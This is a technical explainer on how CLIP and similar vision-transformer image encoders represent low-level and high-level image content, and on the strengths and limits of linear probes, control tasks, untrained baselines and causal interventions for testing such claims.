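# How CLIP and Similar Image Encoders Get from Low-Level Image Features to Scene Content, and How This Is Probed

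## CLIP, its image encoder and the claim to be tested

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and the text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on pictures and captions from the web so that a picture and its own caption get similar vectors. For example, the vector for a photograph of a dog on a beach should be close to the vector for "a dog on a beach" and far from the vector for "a red bus in the rain".

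Image encoders of this kind are part of many larger systems. A chatbot that answers questions about photographs typically uses one to turn each image into vectors, which a language model then works from. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, joined 70 image encoders to each of three small language models and scored the 210 combinations on eleven benchmarks. Encoders trained with captions took the top places, and OpenAI's original CLIP, in its best pairing, still came 25th. The best result for DINOv2, a family of encoders that learn from images without any text, was 60th.

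According to a common account of these encoders, the first stages of the network detect edges, colours and textures, later stages assemble them into parts and objects, and the final output is a high-level description of the scene. Some parts of this account are better supported than others. Telling them apart requires knowing fairly exactly what CLIP computes and what its training rewards.

### Training by matching

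Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the web. To make the collection broad, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia.

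CLIP's developers first tried training a network to predict each caption word by word. This transformer language model learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted which words the caption contained and ignored their order. Training the network to pick out the right caption from a batch, instead of predicting its words, was another four times more efficient, and CLIP uses this method.

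Take a batch of $N$ pairs. Scale every vector to length 1, and call the image vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and the caption vectors $y_1, \dots, y_N$. The dot product $x_i \cdot y_j$ is then the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$: 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, −1 if they are opposite. Dividing by a number $\tau$, the temperature, gives a score $s_{ij} = x_i \cdot y_j / \tau$, and the loss that training tries to reduce is

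$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The first term is small when image $i$ scores much higher with its own caption than with the other captions in the batch. The second term compares caption $i$ with all the images in the same way, so the loss is called symmetric. A low temperature magnifies small differences in similarity. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and let training adjust it, but capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100. Their batches held 32,768 pairs.

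A batch of two is enough to see the mechanism. Suppose the encoders currently give these cosine similarities:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red bus in the rain" |
|---|---|---|
| photo of the dog | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| photo of the bus | 0.25 | 0.28 |

At a temperature of 0.07, the dog photo's scores are 4.29 and 2.86. The first term of the formula turns these into a probability of 0.81 for the right caption, so the loss is −log 0.81, or 0.21. For the bus photo, the probability is 0.61 and the loss is 0.50. When captions are matched to photos instead, the probability of the right photo is 0.67 for the dog caption (loss 0.40) and 0.76 for the bus caption (loss 0.28). The average loss is 0.35, compared with 0.69 for blind guessing. Training changes the weights of both encoders to raise the two similarities on the diagonal and lower the other two. It pushes hardest on the 0.25 between the bus photo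 and the dog caption, the higher of the two mismatched similarities. With the same similarities and a temperature of 0.01, the average loss would be only 0.014.

Under this loss, the image vector only needs to capture whatever separates its caption from the others in the batch. In the batch above, telling "dog" from "bus" would be enough, and so would telling "sand-coloured" from "red". A batch of 32,768 is far more demanding, since it will contain many dogs, but it still doesn't require a full account of the picture.

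The same matching can be used to classify images without further training. One writes each category name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", runs the sentences through the text encoder, and picks the category whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled examples. The best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points by using the template instead of the bare category name, and another 3.5 by averaging over 80 templates. Bare names work less well partly because some are ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has one "crane" category for the bird and another for the machine.

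### From patches to one vector

OpenAI trained CLIP with two kinds of image encoder, convolutional networks and vision transformers. Most later work uses the transformers, whose design comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). OpenAI's largest CLIP transformer, ViT-L/14, works as follows.

The network cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels on a side. A patch holds 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels, three colour values each), and a learned linear map turns them into a vector of 1,024 numbers, called the patch token. The network then adds a learned vector to each patch token for the patch's position in the grid. It also puts an extra token, the class token, at the front, which starts out the same for every picture. The resulting 257 tokens pass through 24 layers.

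Each layer has two blocks. The first is attention, the only place where tokens exchange information. It consists of 16 heads working in parallel. In each head, every token produces a query, a key and a value, all of them short vectors. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, after rescaling, determines how much of the second token's value flows to the first. The second block is a small two-layer network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes every token separately. Both blocks add their result to what was already there. In the notation of Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, with $Z^l$ for all the tokens after layer $l$ and a normalisation step left out,

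$$\hat{Z}^{l} = Z^{l-1} + \mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1}), \qquad Z^{l} = \hat{Z}^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l}),$$

where MSA stands for multi-head self-attention. The tokens are thus running sums, and what an early layer wrote can survive to the end unless a later layer cancels it.

After layer 24, the network multiplies the class token by a learned matrix $P$, which reduces it from 1,024 numbers to 768. The result is the image embedding, which lies in the joint space, where image and caption vectors can be compared. The network doesn't use the patch tokens from the last layer, so information in them reaches the embedding only if the class token already contains it.

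Newer encoders change some of this. The encoder in *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) is trained to classify each image–caption pair separately as a match or mismatch. It forms its output by attention over the patch tokens instead of using a class token, and its training also includes writing captions and filling in masked patches. The encoder in *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keeps CLIP's contrastive loss but pools the patch tokens and the class token together, and its training continues on captioned video.

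In all three cases the output is a vector and contains no words. It can be compared with captions, but someone has to supply them. Radford and colleagues list this as a limitation of CLIP, which can only select from the concepts it is given, whereas a captioning system could generate something new. Calling such a vector a "description" is therefore a figure of speech until someone specifies what would make that claim true.

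### Low-level, high-level and description

In this report, a low-level feature is a property determined entirely by the pixels of a small region, such as a colour, an edge or a texture. High-level content is what stays the same when the pixels change but the subject does not, such as the category of an object, the kind of place or the activity. Vision scientists often add a middle level. *Applying artificial vision models to human scene understanding*, a brain-imaging study, classes lines, edges and junctions as low-level, groupings of them as mid-level, and meaning and category as high-level.

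*Scene content is predominantly conveyed by high spatial frequencies*, another study of the visual brain, points out that low-level features taken together already carry all the visual information in an image, and that further processing only makes some of it explicit. The same is true of an encoder. No layer can add facts about this particular picture that the pixels lacked, so whatever increases with depth must be how accessible the content is, meaning how simple a rule is enough to read it off.

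The line between low-level and high-level is sometimes blurry, and colour words can fall on either side of it. The yellow of a single patch is low-level. The yellow of a lemon is harder to place, because yellow is much of what separates a lemon from a lime. But a lemon in a black-and-white photograph is still a lemon, so the category is high-level and the pixel colour is a cue to it. "The bus is red" is also high-level, since it stays true at dusk, when the pixels are closer to brown. A feature can appear late in the network without being high-level. Gandelsman and colleagues found an attention head in the next-to-last layer of a ViT-L model whose output lines up with phrases like "a charcoal gray color" and "sepia-toned photograph", and one in the last layer that tracks textures such as houndstooth.

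A word printed on a sign consists of edges, but what it spells stays the same when the typeface changes, so its spelling is high-level by the definition above, even if it has nothing to do with the rest of the scene. CLIP does pick this up. When Radford and colleagues turned the sentences of a sentiment test into images, a linear classifier on CLIP's vectors scored 80.5%, about as well as a simple method that had the actual text. On handwritten digits, however, zero-shot CLIP scored only 88%, less than a basic classifier on the raw pixels. Radford and colleagues found almost nothing resembling those digits in the training data. Invariance comes in degrees, and it may cover only the kinds of variation that were common in training.

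Textures that identify an animal cause the most trouble in experiments, because a patch of zebra stripes gives the right answer in almost any collection of photographs. "Zebra" can therefore look readable in a layer that represents only stripes. When Radford and colleagues used CLIP's embeddings to look for duplicate pictures, photographs of two different soccer balls came out nearly identical, as one would hope if the embeddings capture high-level content. But two copies of the same furry or striped picture, resized by different algorithms, could have surprisingly dissimilar embeddings. The final embedding mostly represents the subject but is still sensitive to fine pixel detail.

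The distinction between low-level and high-level content works if one applies it to tests rather than to single neurons or layers. A test of high-level content has to break the usual link with the low-level cue, for example by using grey lemons, striped sofas, or the same word in an odd typeface. *Spatial frequency supports the emergence of categorical representations in visual cortex* cites evidence that low-level and categorical signals overlap in time and place in the brain, and therefore questions whether the distinction is useful at all, which seems too strong for the purpose of this report.

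A scene description here means content that specifies which objects are present, which properties each has, and how they are related. The list "red, blue, cube, ball, left of" is high-level content but not a scene description, because it fits a red cube to the left of a blue ball and a blue cube to the left of a red ball equally well. This definition is similar to the one in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, which characterises what people extract from a scene as objects, their spatial and semantic relations, and their interactions with the surroundings. The study matched brain activity with language-model vectors of scene captions, and attributed the quality of the match to information in the whole caption that the individual words did not carry.

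### Why a transformer need not go from simple to complex

Much of the intuition that image models detect edges first and objects later comes from convolutional networks, whose architecture encourages that order. A unit in the first layer covers a window a few pixels wide, and units cover wider areas only in later layers. An early unit therefore cannot respond to a whole dog, because its window is too small to contain one.

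A vision transformer has no such window. Any token can draw on any other from the first layer on, and at the start of training the position vectors do not encode which patches are neighbours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers of trained models attend to most of the image. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared the two designs layer by layer, measuring how similarly two layers arrange the same set of pictures. The convolutional networks had distinct early and late stages. In the transformers, early and late layers were much more alike, and roughly the lowest quarter of the layers corresponded to the lower half of a convolutional network. The running sum explains much of this similarity. When Raghu and colleagues trained a transformer without it at one block, the layers before and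 after that block no longer resembled each other.

A transformer may learn the simple-to-complex order anyway, because that order works well for recognising things. Raghu and colleagues found that after training on 300 million images, some early heads attended only to nearby patches. When large models were trained only on the much smaller ImageNet, their early heads did not learn to do this, and the models performed worse. A head can also attend to the whole picture without computing anything complex. In the first layer, it can compare opposite corners, but only by their raw patch colours and positions, and getting from there to "dog" presumably takes several steps.

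Both papers studied classifiers trained on labelled photographs, so applying their results to CLIP is an inference from the shared architecture. That inference implies that if CLIP shows a progression with depth, the progression comes from training and can't be deduced from the design.

### The claim in four premises

Recent papers describe this progression with varying confidence. *SPIDER* (2026) is among the more confident, stating that CLIP's layers 1 to 6 handle edges, textures and simple shapes, and that layer 24 reaches "coherent semantic units". Its evidence is a set of images in which the most-attended tokens are scattered in early layers and clustered by the end, which shows where attention goes but little about what the tokens contain. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) has better grounds for a similar summary (colours and simple textures, then objects, then whole scenes) because it uses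 features extracted from six layers of a large CLIP model. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) is more cautious. In the smaller CLIP model it examines, perceptual features dominate at every depth, and the share of object-level and abstract features rises gradually.

Even if the boldest version of the claim were right about the layers, it would not show that the encoder turns low-level features into a description of the scene, or that it does so because of captions. The full claim needs four premises.

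1. High-level content becomes more accessible with depth. A simple rule should read off categories, places and activities better from late layers than from early ones, on tests where colour and texture do not give the answer away. This leaves open whether low-level information disappears, and whether the peak is at the very end. Bolya and colleagues found the best features for many tasks in intermediate layers.

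2. The output is built from that content. Something can be easy to read from a middle layer and never reach the embedding, since only the class token gets there. Settling this means finding out which layers and heads write the final embedding, and which parts of the picture they draw on.

3. What the output contains amounts to a scene description. High zero-shot accuracy is weak evidence for this, because, as *Clipstral* (2026) points out, the labels in standard classification benchmarks refer to whatever dominates the foreground. A vector that held only the main object would do well on them. There are signs that CLIP's embedding leans that way. In an example from *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), a dog and a table appear in two pictures, and moving the dog from the centre to the edge is enough to drop "dog" from the concepts that weigh most in the embedding. Beyond coverage there is the matter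 of whether the embedding says which properties belong to which object.

4. Training on captions is what produces all this. The obvious rivals are the architecture, the sheer amount of data, and the possibility that any training which makes a network tell pictures apart would lead to much the same place. If an encoder that had never met a caption showed the same progression and the same content at the end, language would deserve little of the credit.

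## What a probe can and cannot show

To test the first premise, that high-level content becomes more accessible with depth, researchers must decide what counts as a simple rule for reading that content from the encoder's vectors. Most use a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained to predict some property of the image from those vectors. Probes take little compute and work on any layer, so many claims about CLIP's internals are based on them, but a high score is easy to overinterpret.

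### How a linear probe works

The researcher runs labelled pictures through the encoder with its weights frozen and stores the vector $h$ that the encoder computes for each picture at one layer. Some of the pictures serve to train the probe and the rest to test it. If the property is a category, the probe is

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where $W$ has one row of weights per category, $b$ has one constant per category, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. The usual score is accuracy, the share of test pictures that the probe gets right.

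If the property is a quantity $y$, such as how far to the left a ball lies, the probe is a linear regression with predictions $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$. Its score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the probe does no better than guessing the average every time.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers because they take readings in many places without affecting the network. On ResNet-50, their probes for the ImageNet categories had an error of 99% at the input and 31% after the last block, and the error fell at almost every step between them. The training loss rewards linear separability only at the last layer, so this steady improvement was a by-product. The 99% figure makes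 the starting point look worse than it is, because Alain and Bengio kept the probes small by averaging each channel over the whole picture, which left the input probe with only the mean red, green and blue values.

A high probe score directly supports only the claim that a property is decodable from a layer, meaning that a probe can predict it for new pictures. People also use high scores to support two stronger claims. One is that the property organises the layer, meaning that pictures get different vectors largely because they differ in this property. The other is that the network uses the property, so that its output would change if the layer lacked it.

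*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, also distinguishes decoding information from showing that the model uses it. It adds a harder test of decodability, in which the same probe must work without refitting on inputs the experimenter has altered. For a "zebra" probe, those inputs might include images of striped sofas. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's 2023 criteria, under which information counts as represented only if the system uses it for its task.

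### Why depth cannot add information

An encoder computes every layer from the pixels alone. Write $T$ for the property, $X$ for the picture, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ for all the tokens of an earlier and a later layer. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and the data processing inequality says that computation can't increase it:

$$I(T; H_2) \le I(T; H_1) \le I(T; X).$$

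If a probe does better on all of a later layer's tokens than on all of an earlier layer's, the earlier layer already contained the information, and the layers in between made it easier to read. This doesn't hold for a single token. The class token, for example, gets all its information about a particular picture from the patches. When a probe on the class token improves with depth, part of the gain may come from information moving into that token rather than becoming more abstract.

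Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between information and access by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal printout of the image file. The printout contains no less information, but a person could quickly recognize the lion only from the photograph.

A two-pixel picture shows how a layer can make information easier for a linear probe to read without adding any. Let each pixel, $a$ and $b$, be 0 for black or 1 for white, and let the property be whether they match. A linear rule computes $ua + vb + c$ and outputs "match" if the result is positive. The two matching pictures require $c > 0$ and $u + v + c > 0$, which add up to $u + v + 2c > 0$. The two mixed pictures require $u + c \le 0$ and $v + c \le 0$, which add up to $u + v + 2c \le 0$. No linear rule can satisfy both, and the best one gets three of the four pictures right. Suppose a layer also computes the product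 $ab$. The expression $1 - a - b + 2ab$ is linear in $a$, $b$ and $ab$, and it equals 1 for matching pixels and 0 otherwise, so a linear probe on this layer can score 100%.

Object categories are harder to read from pixels for the same kind of reason. A dog can be anywhere in the picture and have almost any colour, so no fixed weighting of pixels picks out dogs. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the visual cues it tested in models that combine an image encoder with a language model. Linear probes scored only 13 to 32% right after the step that turns patches into vectors, and did best late in the encoder or early in the language model.

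*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines usable information as how much a reader can learn from a vector when limited to a chosen set of functions. An encrypted message contains all the information about the enemy's plans, but a reader who can't break the code gets none of it, so decrypting the message creates usable information. Under suitable restrictions on the reader, the measure reduces to $R^2$.

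A linear decoder can also recover less from deeper layers. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well a linear decoder can reconstruct a layer's input from its output in nine convolutional networks. In seven of them, the share of the variance recovered fell from about 100% in the first layer whose filters cover more than one position to between 10 and 40% in the last such layer. How strongly a layer compressed its input predicted the loss more consistently than depth did.

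A low probe score does not show that the information is gone. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) probed for objects and their usual colours in greyscale pictures. In Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, two chatbots that accept images, probe scores were low in the image encoder but rose again inside the language model. By the data processing inequality, the encoder's output must have contained what the later probes found. Either the encoder stored it nonlinearly, or averaging the patch tokens before probing hid it.

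### Control tasks and the size of the probe

A probe has weights of its own, so it may learn the task instead of revealing something about the layer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model, to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. Because the tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can only learn them by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

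A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer was barely more accurate on parts of speech (97.3%) but much more accurate on the random tags (92.8%), so its selectivity was only 4.5. The choice of score can also change which layer looks best. Accuracy on parts of speech was slightly higher for ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than for its second (96.6%), but selectivity was higher for the second (31.4) than for the first (26.0).

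High selectivity makes memorisation a less likely explanation for a probe's accuracy, but the probe may still rely on something that correlates with the target property, such as stripes in pictures of zebras. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore overstates what selectivity shows when it takes a high score to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". The method for measuring selectivity also needs adapting for images, because photographs, unlike words, rarely recur. One could, for example, give each object category an arbitrary label.

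In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the reasoning behind small probes. They argue that if the aim is to estimate how much information a layer has about a property, a better probe always gives a closer estimate, whatever its size, and learning the task is no different from finding the information. By the same argument, they show that the vectors of BERT, another language model, contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. They conclude that the field needs a proper definition of how easy information is to extract.

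Both sides have a point, but they measure different things. For images, we already know the answer to the question about total information, because the pixels contain all of it. The first premise is about access, which is defined by what a limited probe can extract. *Conditional probing* (2021) usefully refines this by measuring what a layer makes usable beyond a baseline. If the baseline were the picture's average colour, a layer would get no credit for recognising lemons by their yellow.

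### Untrained networks as a baseline

Another check is to run the same probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Probes on such networks often do surprisingly well. When Alain and Bengio probed a small untrained network on handwritten digits, its random layers reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%, so 98% accuracy on a trained version would have shown almost nothing about the effect of training.

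Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why random layers do so well. Suppose a layer computes $d$ random functions of the picture, and the property varies smoothly enough that some weighted average over infinitely many such functions would reproduce it exactly. A linear probe on the layer can then use $d$ of them as a sample from that average. As with any average of independent draws, the expected squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/d$. To get $k$ properties within a total squared error of $\epsilon$, with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to have

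$$d \ge \frac{k K^2 R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta},$$

where $K$ limits the size of the random functions and $R$ measures how complicated the properties are. A wide enough layer therefore passes the linear probe without having learned anything.

Kutluozen and colleagues first tested this on a case where they knew the right answer. They drew random points in a square, encoded each point's two coordinates with 256 fixed random cosine waves, and fed the result to a small network. When the network had random weights, a width of about 100 was enough for a linear probe to recover both coordinates almost perfectly.

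Real encoders are not quite in this regime. For a more realistic test, Kutluozen and colleagues generated 10,000 cartoon scenes of four people and two animals in an underwater style, and another 10,000 with the same layouts in a Wild West style. They probed for the twelve numbers that specify the figures' positions. On the class token of DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, the probe reached an average $R^2$ of 0.88, compared with 0.33 for an untrained copy. Much of that gap came from the probe's regression penalty on large weights. The untrained network's vectors vary much less, so the probe needs larger weights to recover the positions from them. When Kutluozen and colleagues tuned the penalty for each network, the average $R^2$ rose to 0.66 for the untrained copy and only to 0.91 for the trained one.

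### Predicting the vector from the property

To find out whether a property organises a layer, Kutluozen and colleagues turn the probe around. Instead of predicting the properties $z(x)$ of a picture $x$ from its vector $f(x)$, they predict the vector from the properties and ask how much of its variance they explain:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - Wz(x) - \mu \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E}f \rVert^2},$$

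where $W$ and $\mu$ are the best-fitting weights and constants. They call this reverse predictivity. Imagine a vector of 100 independent numbers with equal variance, twelve of which are the positions of the figures. An ordinary probe recovers the positions perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 1. The reverse $R^2$ is only 0.12, because the other 88 numbers have nothing to do with position.

Even in the best case, twelve properties can explain variance in only twelve directions. The reverse $R^2$ therefore can't exceed the share of variance in the layer's twelve leading principal components, the directions along which its vectors vary most. In general, if $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the variances along the principal components and $r$ is the number of independent properties, the ceiling is

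$$C_r = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}.$$

Dividing the reverse $R^2$ by $C_r$ makes encoders with different spreads of variance easier to compare. Spectral concentration is computed by rescaling the $r$ leading components to equal variance, then averaging the fraction of each component's variance that a linear function of the properties explains. It shows whether the properties correspond to the layer's main directions, regardless of how much variance those directions have.

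In the last test, Kutluozen and colleagues checked whether a probe transfers between drawing styles. They trained it on one style and applied it to the other, after subtracting each style's average vector. If the encoder represents position independently of style, the same directions should work in both. They scored this test by correlation because the vectors have different scales in the two styles.

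On DINOv3's class token, the reverse $R^2$ was 0.18, against 0.02 for the untrained copy. This roughly tenfold gap is far larger than the one the ordinary probe showed. The table gives Kutluozen and colleagues' results with tuned penalties, averaged over the two styles, and includes raw pixels for comparison.

| | Ordinary $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Correlation across styles |
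|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, trained | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| DINOv3, untrained | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| CLIP, trained | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| CLIP, untrained | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Raw pixels | 0.995 | 0.17 | 0.42 | – | – |

Training raised the reverse $R^2$ of all six transformers in the study by 0.15 to 0.24 over their untrained copies. But trained and untrained CLIP scored nearly the same on the transfer test, so there is little evidence that CLIP's training made the position directions independent of style.

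Raw pixels beat both encoders on the ordinary probe and on the share of the ceiling, which is a reason not to read these scores as degrees of abstraction. Every figure in these scenes moves within its own lane, so its position is close to a low-level property. On another test set, with a single object against a plain background, an untrained CLIP had a reverse $R^2$ of 0.90, compared with 0.15 for the trained one. An encoder that stays close to its input can score high when a few simple properties account for most of the differences between the pictures. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat their tests as necessary conditions. A high score does not establish that the encoder learned the chosen properties, though a low score rules out that they dominate the layer.

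The results on photographs are more relevant to high-level content. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no attributes, an ordinary probe on CLIP's image embedding reached an $R^2$ of 0.41, compared with 0.12 for an untrained copy. The reverse $R^2$ was 0.19, which is 0.28 of its ceiling, compared with 0.11 of the ceiling for the untrained copy. DINOv3's class token also reached 0.28 of the ceiling. The attributes are therefore partly decodable and account for some of the main differences between embeddings, but most of the variance comes from other factors. This is unsurprising for CLIP, because its training captions can mention anything from the background to the kind of photograph.

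### Why variance is not importance

Kutluozen and colleagues don't expect pretrained encoders to reach the top of their scale. In the simulation with the square, a network trained to report the coordinates reached a reverse $R^2$ of 0.99 when training penalised large weights and 0.78 when it did not, though a probe read the coordinates perfectly in both cases. Training for general use puts no comparable pressure on an encoder to favour one list of properties. Kutluozen and colleagues also note that their variance-based measures undervalue the encoding of a property if it matters in only a few pictures, lies along a direction with little variance, shares its direction with other properties, or follows a curve, as does hue, which runs from red through the other colours and back.

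Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, give the strongest reason not to equate variance with importance. They trained a small network to output two things about a string of 32 bits: the value of one particular bit, and whether the sum of four others was odd. It learned both perfectly. In the last hidden layer, the single bit accounted for far more variance than the sum, and a plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters that reflected only the single bit. Yet when the researchers shifted the layer's vectors along the direction for the sum, the network's output for the sum flipped, while its output for the single bit stayed the same except under very large shifts.

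They found similar imbalances in image classifiers that had learned to identify the colour, texture and shape of objects. Colour dominated the final pooling layer of plain convolutional networks, whereas shape dominated in ResNets, which add each block's output to a running sum, as transformers do. How much variance a property takes up therefore depends partly on the architecture.

For CLIP's final embedding, variance may matter somewhat more than these results suggest. Caption vectors have length 1, so a small difference between two image embeddings along some direction can change their similarity to any caption only slightly, although a low temperature magnifies small differences. This argument doesn't apply to earlier layers, because later layers can amplify small differences.

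### Removing a probed direction

Whether the network uses a property is a causal question, so answering it requires an intervention. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) remove the property and observe how the network's output changes. They train a linear probe, delete the directions it relies on from every vector, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they run the rest of the network on the altered vectors. Since any damage to the vectors might hurt performance, they compare the result with that of deleting the same number of random directions. They also give the network the correct labels back and retrain its later part to see whether performance recovers.

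A probe on BERT identified whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Deleting this information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. A probe identified parts of speech with 92% accuracy, and deleting that information cut word prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while random deletions cut it only to 90%. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much deleting a property reduced word prediction accuracy.

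The size of such drops depends heavily on the deletion method. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated some of the experiments and found that the original procedure removes far too much. For labels of grammatical relations, it removed hundreds of directions, and removing as many random ones did even more harm. LEACE, a newer method that provably removes all linear information about a property, had to remove only 41. This lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 86.8%, compared with 93.7% for random deletions. For parts of speech, the drop shrank from 32 points to 4. BERT seems to use both properties, but much less than it first appeared.

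The same method can be applied to vision models. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) report in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* that deleting the signal for whether two patches belong to the same object reduces performance. With CLIP, one could delete the direction for a property at some layer, run the remaining layers, and check whether the image still matches the right captions. If nothing changes, the property may still have been used in an earlier layer, or it may survive in a nonlinear form that later layers can read.

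An alternative is activation patching, which copies a token's vector from one picture's run into another's and checks whether the output changes to match. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count black shapes and compared patching with linear probes. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly from a shape's tokens, yet copying such a token from a picture with two shapes into a picture with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes read the count from those tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying them had no effect.

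The class token showed a similar mismatch. Probes could read the count from it by the middle layers, but copying it changed the answer only near the end of the network, presumably because attention was still updating it. Part of the mismatch follows from the architecture and would apply to the original CLIP transformers too, since they don't use the patch tokens from the last layer.

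## What can be read from each layer

According to the first premise, a simple rule can read high-level content better from late layers than from early ones. To test this, researchers fit the same kind of readout to many layers of one encoder and compare the scores. Object categories become easier to read through the last layer, whereas an object's position, its distance from the camera and the lighting are mostly easiest to read before the last layer.

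### Categories and pixels in SigLIP 2

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained linear probes to predict ImageNet categories from different layers of a SigLIP 2 encoder. They also trained a decoder on 3 million images to reconstruct an image's pixels from a layer's vectors. From layer 0 to layer 26, the last layer, probe accuracy rose steadily from 12.8% to 86.3%, while reconstruction quality fell from 29.6 to 20.9 decibels.

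The decibel figure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the rebuilt picture and the original, then

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}.$$

A drop of 10 decibels means ten times the squared error. A score of 29.6 corresponds to a typical error of about 3% of the range from black to white, and 20.9 to about 9%, so the squared error grew roughly sevenfold between the first layer and the last.

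PSNR compares images pixel by pixel, so misplaced detail lowers the score sharply. If a decoder reproduces a fine black-and-white checkerboard perfectly but shifts it by one square, every pixel is wrong and the score is 0 decibels. A plain grey rectangle would score 6. If a late layer represents "fine checkerboard" but not the exact placement of the squares, a reconstruction from it would lose many decibels while keeping what most viewers would notice.

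Tong and colleagues interpret the two curves as a fundamental trade-off, in which deeper layers discard fine spatial detail in favour of abstract features. The data fit this but don't establish it, since a network could in principle make categories easier to read without losing any pixel information. The decoder also causes part of the fall in fidelity. Tong and colleagues caution that their figures depend on the pictures they trained it on, and cite evidence that more or better-targeted data reduces the loss.

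Even the last layer keeps a lot of visual detail. In the same study, Tong and colleagues trained image generators to produce last-layer SigLIP 2 vectors, which a decoder turned into pixels. These generators scored higher on two image-generation benchmarks than generators that used the compressed codes of variational autoencoders, which are networks built to reconstruct images.

The rising curve supports the first premise, but ImageNet is an easy test because colour and texture are enough to identify many of its categories. A probe at layer 0 already reaches 12.8% accuracy, 128 times chance, probably by using these cues.

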